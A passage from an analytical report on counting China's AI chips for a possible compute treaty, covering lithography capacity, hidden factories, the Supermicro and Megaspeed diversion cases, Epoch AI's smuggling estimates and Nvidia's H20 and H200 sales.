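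Twenty-five machines would add only about 7% to the 340 from ASML. But under the assumptions above, if they performed as well as ASML's, they could handle 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, not far below the estimate for all of SMIC's advanced lines. The 25 machines may be slower or less precise, and delays at Chinese suppliers have already held back output.

Chinese EUV machines are much further off. Epoch expects that they probably won't be ready until after 2030, which would leave SMIC unable to make anything denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade. Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* reported earlier claims that Huawei would begin EUV production in 2026, but said the company had yet to prove it. A Tsinghua University approach would generate the light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but Tom's Hardware describes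 it as still an academic project.

A working Chinese EUV machine would make the count less accurate in two ways, neither of which would appear in Dutch records. EUV replaces several DUV exposures with one, so each wafer would take less machine time, with fewer chances for error. It would also allow denser chips. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to, so the same number of wafers could eventually provide about twice the computing power.

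China might also obtain an EUV machine from one of ASML's existing customers. According to a Bloomberg report, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives in June 2026 that Washington believed one could be operating in China (summarised in Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied it. The company services its EUV machines, so it should know where they are, but it also has a strong interest in saying that none is missing. If two parties this well informed can disagree about the location of a bus-sized machine, a treaty would need to let someone check the serial numbers at each customer's factory.

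### Can China hide a chip factory?

A secret factory would make most of these records irrelevant, so it matters whether anyone could build one. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that rival states could easily verify a halt in the production of new AI chips, because chip factories are so expensive, large and fragile. They consider monitoring new construction ready to use now, with no technical obstacles, as is verifying that a factory has shut, for example from satellite images and electricity use. They rate inspections of working factories as less ready.

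Huawei's building programme provides some evidence that chip factories are hard to hide. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs behind shell companies. By their figures, Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Independent analysts found the factories and followed the spending despite the shell companies. A covert factory would also have needed years of deliveries from Dutch, Japanese and American toolmakers, each of which would have recorded them.

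Finding a factory does not reveal what it makes. The House committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics is preparing a 7-nanometre line at its existing factory in Shanghai, and says the suppliers involved remain unidentified. An old factory with a new line inside might look much the same from a satellite, so a state that wanted to cheat could hide a production line in a known factory.

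A 10^27 FLOP training run lasting 90 days at a third of peak speed needs about 190,000 H100e, or about 380,000 Ascend 950s. At 35% yield and 75% packaging success, making those Ascends takes roughly 20,000 wafers. One immersion scanner could print them in about ten months on the assumptions above, and SMIC's advanced lines could print them in ten days. Diverting that many wafers over a year would take less than 3% of SMIC's advanced output, well within the uncertainty of any outside estimate. Huawei would still need memory for the chips.

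Hiding a whole factory should also become easier over time. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that domestic suppliers' share of China's chipmaking-tool sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. As factories buy more tools at home, foreign governments have fewer deliveries to notice. Huawei also plans to get more from older processes by stacking logic dies. It is starting with a phone chip in 2026 and expects to extend this to its Ascend chips in 2030. Epoch finds that export controls do not cover most of the machines needed to stack two layers, so a factory could make more powerful AI chips with few extra purchases that need a licence.

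Monitors could still look for large buildings that use a lot of electricity, but ordinary chip factories also fit that description, and China is building many of them. Barnett and colleagues' argument is strongest if an agreement stops all new construction, because any new cleanroom would then be suspicious. If China may keep expanding its production of 28-nanometre chips, monitors will have to tell permitted factories from forbidden ones, even though both can use the same scanners.

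## Nvidia servers diverted after sale

China can also add to its stock of AI chips by obtaining Nvidia servers that American export rules forbid it to buy. TSMC's production records and Nvidia's sales records both include these servers' chips, but the chips go missing after a buyer in a third country takes delivery. Two large cases have come to light, though only one has led to charges.

### The Supermicro indictment

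Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send these servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia, which it calls Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. According to the department, Supermicro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave Supermicro false paperwork naming Company-1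 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it could not have stored or used so many, and that most of those it ordered for the defendants went to China, but they do not claim that all of the servers did. Their firmest figure for servers sent to China is at least $510 million, for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, a Blackwell model about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. That makes about 141,000 H100e. At the same average price, $510 million would have bought about 29,000 H100e.

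Supermicro audited the servers at Company-1's premises in August 2025. The Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect them that December, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors say the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They call this an attempt to pass the inspections, so the replicas may not have convinced anyone. Epoch says the bureau in charge of export controls put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public.

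On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea is the best evidence so far that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, took part. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang had not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due in November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Ron Patel, 2026), which survives as a forum repost, gives a new date of March 2027.

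Supermicro is not a defendant. After the charges, it said the alleged conduct broke its policies, and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1 or its customers. Bloomberg's sources identified the company as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of the buyers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies any business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not reach OBON for comment.

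### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company, founded in 2023, that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 processors, according to reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia had catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e if, as Epoch assumes, four-fifths of them were B200s.

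A processor missing from Nvidia's catalogue is not necessarily in China. It might have been in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia had not visited, or Megaspeed might have resold it lawfully. Epoch's model therefore allows for between zero and 50,000 diverted chips. Epoch also believes Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies, because they bought from different suppliers.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The Malaysian ministry disputed this in November 2026. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* quotes the ministry as saying it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or its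 Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The ministry said any visits were part of its routine monitoring of data centres.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defended the company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes him as saying, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." The remark contains no number, so it does not explain the gap of 50,000. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board had earlier opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

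The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024 and included an in-person check in Singapore, alongside local police, in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police are also investigating.

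Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could explain the gap, but other governments may want to repeat it because Megaspeed is paying for this one. The results could also go out of date quickly if servers move. Earlier in 2026, a data-centre landlord in Malaysia gave another cloud company 68.4 megawatts of capacity it had set aside for Megaspeed, and any Megaspeed servers in that space would have had to move.

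### Estimating the total from known cases

Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e of chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, enough for between one and eight simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP if the chips run at a third of peak speed. The estimate combines two models, one based on chips that left lawful channels and the other on chips on sale in China.

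The first, the diversion model, starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. They range from one involving a student with six older A100 chips to the Supermicro orders, and total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of the H100e.

Epoch then lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. For Supermicro it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, and it applies a general discount, typically 20%, to all the cases. It also raises the total to allow for undiscovered smuggling, using a median detection rate of 25%.

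A simplified calculation shows how these adjustments work. Using the midpoint of each range, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the smaller cases 30,000. Taking 80% of the sum leaves about 153,000. If investigators and reporters have found only a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch instead runs a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, and gets a median of about 530,000 with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

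Most of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%, which nearly reproduces Epoch's whole range. Epoch's 90% interval for the rate is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The upper limit matters less than the lower one, since a rate of 60% would still give about 255,000.

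No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch relies on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals. The argument seems reasonable for a company with invoices and shipping documents, but it doesn't justify choosing 25% over 15% or 40%.

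The model also multiplies any mistake about a known case, because after the 20% discount and the division by 25%, each H100e of alleged diversion adds about three H100e to the total. If the census found all of Megaspeed's processors, the simplified estimate would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000. If all 50,000 had gone to China, it would rise to about 790,000. Epoch might also revise the detection rate in either case, so these figures only show how much the total depends on one unresolved investigation.

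### Estimating the total from Chinese sellers

Epoch's resale model multiplies the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the number each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

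Epoch estimates that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024. The number of chips each sold is far less certain, at between 204 and 12,000 a year. The geometric means of these ranges are 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would put the total number smuggled at roughly 145,000.

Epoch widens its range for the number of sellers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters counted them. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in those months and that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth.

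The estimate also depends on how closely sellers' volumes are linked. If they all rose and fell together, every seller could reach 12,000 chips in the same year, and the total would be very large. If they were independent, high and low volumes would mostly cancel out, and the range would be too narrow. Epoch's model therefore combines a factor shared by the whole market with separate variation for each seller. It gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

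### Combining the two models

Epoch averages the simulated results of the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because both models produce a few extremely high totals that raise the averages more than the low totals reduce them.

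Averaging the two models also narrows the interval, because a very low result from one is usually averaged with a more ordinary result from the other. The lower limit rises to 290,000, compared with no more than 230,000 for either model alone. This narrowing is justified only if the models' errors are independent. The models share some evidence, including five small cases that appear in both lists, and Epoch acknowledges that the chips in the *Financial Times* report may include some from the Supermicro case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater than the published interval suggests.

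The total covers only hardware that has entered China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow, and ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about a million H100e this way. A Chinese customer could thus be using a processor in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres without anyone having smuggled it.

### How other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the medians in H100 equivalents (H100e), with 90% intervals in brackets.

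| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch converts it | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Each estimate's median lies within the other estimates' intervals, but this agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS.

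The estimates differ partly because of the assumed mix of chips. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. Epoch converts the same chips to about 103,000 H100e because it assumes a third were A100s, which are much slower. Epoch assumes fewer A100s in its own 2024 estimate. For 2025, it assumes about half the smuggled chips were from the Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

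News of a single case can also change these estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. More cases have emerged since Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. Constantin reports that prosecutors charged a California man in the autumn with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold about 7,300 chips.

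Smuggled chips may also provide less computing power than their H100e rating suggests. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* quotes Nvidia as saying that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. ChinaTalk is unsure how usable such chips are in large clusters and whether other engineers can repair them.

### Where the records go wrong

TSMC counted the chips in these cases correctly, and Nvidia knew which companies it had sold them to. Supermicro knew it had delivered servers to Company-1. The records named a false end user, and the recorded location became wrong when the servers left Company-1.

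Supermicro's records would place up to 141,000 H100e in Company-1's country when they were really in China, so they would not count towards a cap on China's total. The Sophgo orders, by contrast, listed the wrong customer but probably the right country.

Supermicro's accounts contained some warning signs. Company-1 provided about 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A monitor with access to the sales ledger would have noticed such a large customer and could have asked whether its data centres had enough space and electricity for its orders. If prosecutors are right, the data centres did not, but the monitor would have needed information from Company-1's own country to find that out.

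Comparing import records with a count of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap. In the Supermicro case, inspectors visited servers in storage, where a replica can look like a working machine. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing machines at random, switching them on and having the chips authenticate themselves. That would take more time than reading labels, and the building's owner would have to allow deeper access.

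### Third countries have to help

The servers in the Megaspeed case went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry. Singapore's police are investigating whether the companies involved then sent them elsewhere, contrary to their declarations. Only Malaysia can check what left its ports. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister said that Malaysia had not opened an investigation, because nobody had presented evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Three days later, about two years after the American investigation began, the trade ministry said that it was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country.

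Malaysia may have few useful records. It requires no permit to import AI chips, and it has required one to re-export high-performance American AI chips only since July 2025. The Business Times, citing trade records that the *New York Times* examined, reports that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. If some of those chips left Malaysia before July 2025, their owner would not have needed a re-export permit. Malaysia also says that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account.

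Diverted servers are much harder to trace after their first import, because a lawful importer has no reason to hide its purchases but a smuggler will mislabel or conceal the next shipment. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, studied transactions between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed but identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes.

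Taiwan, already essential as a supplier state, would also have to help with diverted servers, because Supermicro's passed through it. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung detained people in a related case involving a local company, Albatron. If Bloomberg's sources are right about OBON, Thailand would have to help as well.

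This list could keep growing. A treaty can name its few supplier states in advance, but diverted servers can go through any country with a port and a company able to place an order. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through the United Arab Emirates. The Khan network likewise moved centrifuge parts through places with weak controls.

Malaysia and Singapore might do more to help enforce a treaty than they do to help enforce American export rules. They could join as parties, with a duty to report imports and re-exports of AI chips, instead of being asked to enforce another country's law. But Malaysia wants investment in data centres, and a reporting duty would fall on the companies it is trying to attract.

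### Following chips after delivery

Nvidia already inspects some buyers. One order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to require Nvidia staff to visit and check the installation, according to reporting that Epoch quotes. Epoch still includes those chips in its list of alleged diversions. A single visit can confirm that a server was there that day, but the owner may move it afterwards.

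Continuous tracking could cover the time between visits. Nvidia now requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its Fleet Intelligence system if they want to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Bloomberg report. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. The software runs on the customer's own servers and reports the condition and location of each chip. An earlier version estimated location partly from network delays.

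Outside that requirement, joining is voluntary, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. It has not clarified whether existing partners must enrol. A smuggler could also disconnect a server or remove the software. Nvidia would then know which chip had stopped reporting and its last reported location, which is more than it knows about most chips today, but not where the chip had gone.

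Nvidia has also reportedly removed half the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services with customers outside China. These measures are Nvidia's own policy, so it could relax them. The data also go to an American company, so China might not accept them as evidence.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Such a requirement was still a proposal after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, and industry leaders doubt it would fully stop the illicit trade, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. A rule for new exports would also do little to locate the chips that smugglers have already taken into China.

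## H20 and H200 sales to China under changing US rules

Nvidia has also sold AI chips to China lawfully, and these sales are the best-documented part of China's stock. As a listed company, Nvidia has to publish its revenue, and for several years it designed chips specifically for Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that lawful sales by Nvidia and AMD total about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, and is more confident in this figure than in its other estimates for China. The top of that range is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips.

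### Chips built to fit the limits

The American export controls of October 2022 restricted chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could no longer sell China the A100, the H100's predecessor. It designed the A800 and H800 as replacements, with about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limit on arithmetic speed, which ruled out both replacements. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed.

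| Chip | Lawful sales to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |

ChinaTalk took these figures mostly from Epoch AI's data. The A100 accounts for most of the uncertainty, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and analysts have to estimate China's share. They could assign nearly every sale of a chip made for China, such as the H20, to that country, although Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold some leftover H20s elsewhere in the summer of 2025.

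Revenue gives a rough check on the H20 total. In April 2025 IFP described a pending order for 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. It put the number already in China at roughly 1 million. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month, which would be about 370,000 chips at the same price. Adding these to IFP's 1 million gives a total between 1 million and 1.4 million, depending on how many of them IFP had already counted. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million is a little higher.

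### Arithmetic or memory speed

In H100-equivalents (H100e), 1.5 million H20s look like a modest purchase, but the unit measures only arithmetic performance, so it suits training better than running a finished model.

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, the chip has to read most of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. The arithmetic that follows is quick, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Serving many users at once reduces this waiting, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In training, the chip processes long stretches of text together and does far more arithmetic for each read, so its arithmetic speed matters more.

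The H20 has slow arithmetic but fast memory. IFP estimates that it runs models 20% faster than the H100, so 1.5 million H20s would equal 1.8 million H100s for that purpose, eight times their H100e rating. Huawei's Ascend 910C has the opposite balance and runs models at only about 60% of an H100's speed.

| Chips in China | Peak arithmetic (H100e) | Running models (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million H20s | 224,000 | 1.8 million |
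| 650,000 Ascend 910Cs | 499,000 | 390,000 |

Huawei's chips provide more than twice as much computing power as the H20s when measured by arithmetic speed, but the H20s provide more than four times as much when measured by how fast they run models. The speeds in the right-hand column vary with the model and the number of users, but the gap is so large that this variation could not easily reverse the order.

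A treaty would have to choose a unit before setting a cap. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a state could own about 670,000 H20s, which could run models as fast as 800,000 H100s. However, all 1.5 million H20s in China, working together at a third of their peak speed, could only just complete one 10^27 FLOP training run in 90 days. H100e is a sensible unit if the agreement covers only the size of training runs.

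IFP argues that this distinction is fading because developers now run models to improve them. They use the output as training data, and in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results. IFP wanted export controls to cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, as well as arithmetic. Monitors could avoid part of the problem by recording how many chips of each type are made and converting the counts to a common unit later. Negotiators would still have to agree on the cap, and each side would probably prefer the unit that made its own chips count for less.

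### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government began reviewing licence applications in late July and approved some within weeks. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, Nvidia said it had not yet shipped anything under those licences.

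China had meanwhile become less willing to buy. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from sales under the licences, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis* in its annual report. At the earlier price, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with roughly 370,000 in the last quarter before the ban.

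### The H200 and its conditions

President Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Measured in H100e, an H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of an H20. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its policy of normally refusing such exports with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers for domestic use, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent party had to test the chips in the United States.

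TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing condition meant shipping the chips to the United States before they could go to China. The US government took its share of the sales by charging a 25% tariff on these imports.

These conditions would help with counting chips. Every licensed chip had to pass through an American inspection, and enforcing the 50% limit required unit counts for both countries. The bureau wrote them for export control, but they come closer to production accounting than the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, whose reports leave out Nvidia's chips.

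### What arrived

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers in China, but deliveries remained negligible. That month The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their models mainly on Chinese chips.

The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

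H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but this figure covers all licensed products of the H200's generation, so the H200's own share may be smaller. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

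Eleven days earlier, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* had cited two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. One source said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion, or under $5,500 for each stored chip. Even at the price of the much slower H20, that would have bought only about 270,000 chips. The sources may be wrong, Nvidia may not have recorded all the stored chips as sales, or some may have come through other sellers. Nvidia did not respond to questions about the stockpile. A monitor with access to Nvidia's shipping records could probably explain the discrepancy quickly.

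If the figure is right, the warehouses hold 600,000 H100e, more than all the earlier lawful sales in ChinaTalk's estimate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A treaty that counted only the mainland would leave these chips out of China's total, although Beijing could let them into the mainland by approving the imports.

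### What a complete sales record leaves out

With Nvidia's and AMD's full records, a monitor could confidently set a minimum for the number of chips China had received. The same minimum would apply to the chips China still holds, provided few have failed or left the country. A treaty could deal with such losses by treating every delivered chip as present until its owner proved otherwise.

By ChinaTalk's estimates, the stock of AI chips in China totals 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), including smuggled chips and 904,000 H100e from domestic designers. Lawful purchases make up only a quarter of that stock, so counting them alone gives a minimum well below the likely total.

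Published sales figures are also a poor guide to where chips end up, because companies often report revenue by billing address. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore, according to Fortune, and said it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. American companies accounted for 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data-centre chips billed there. A monitor would need delivery addresses, and even those would not show whether the chips were later resold.

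Sales records also don't show how the chips are used. American rules already banned the use of H20s in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. IFP calculated that the buyers of the 1.3 million H20s on order would have had to spread them over about 500 data centres to obey the rule. It also concluded that Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Tencent had described training a large model, possibly on H20s, in a paper. IFP calculated that the training would have taken at least four months under the size limit, which it thought unlikely. Nvidia's records could not have shown whether Tencent broke the rule, because Tencent had bought its chips legally.

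A chip count also depends on which products it includes. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is about $11,700 a card, close to the price of an H20. A treaty that counted only data-centre processors might miss all of these cards.

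### Either government can change its mind

The United States tightened its rules in April 2025, relaxed them that summer and again in January 2026, and tightened them once more in November 2026. Commercial pressure played a part. AsiaOne reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia also asked to sell its faster Blackwell chips to China and did not get permission. A treaty that relied on American licensing for its figures could have much less data after an election or a trade dispute.

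The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, restricts how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which American rules had generally allowed. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. The formal threshold is 12 million, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 scores about 16,000.

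National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. The United States is therefore trying to control how chips are used after they are sold, which it cannot do with sales records alone. But this depends on data centres to identify and record who owns their customers.

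China can weaken the count by not buying American chips. It has good reasons to refuse them, having seen Washington cut off the H20 without notice, but refusing them is expensive. By the end of October, according to one of CNA's sources, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing has accepted this cost while it builds up its own industry.

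A treaty could strengthen the incentive to refuse imported chips. If monitors can count imports exactly but can only estimate domestic production, a state that dislikes scrutiny has a reason to favour its own factories, even if it doesn't plan to cheat. More of its supply would then avoid the chokepoints that make exact counting possible.

### Whether sales make counting easier

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Huang said that shutting American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Sales could also make monitoring easier, because a chip from Nvidia comes with a record, whereas the highest outside estimates of Huawei's output are several times the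 lowest.

The case against sales is that they add to China's stock of AI chips. IFP estimated that the 1.3 million H20s on order would more than double the number in China. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each one sold to China left one fewer for buyers elsewhere. A later ban can stop replacements, but it does not disable the chips already delivered, which inspectors would eventually have to find.

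The effect of these sales on monitoring depends largely on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Chinese companies bought H200s instead of Ascends, China's total supply would stay about the same and monitors would have records for more of it. At present, imports seem mostly to add to the supply, since H200 prices have tripled, Chinese designers have raised their own prices, and Beijing wants the two kinds of chip for different jobs. In the longer term, Huang may be right that Nvidia's lost sales would help Huawei grow, but Beijing's import limits already protect Huawei from much of that competition.

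If all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered the mainland and Nvidia had a record of each one, China's stock would rise from 1.8 million to 2.4 million H100e, based on ChinaTalk's figures. The recorded share would rise from 25% to 44%, but about 1.4 million H100e would still be unrecorded.

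## An inventory of the world's AI chips and the share nobody can place

Sales records cover only part of China's stock, but a monitor could also count every AI chip sold worldwide, assign as many as possible to known owners, and see how many remain. Epoch AI has been doing this with public information since early 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a first total of more than 15 million H100e. By April, the total was about 20 million, including sales up to the end of 2025.

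### From company accounts to chip counts

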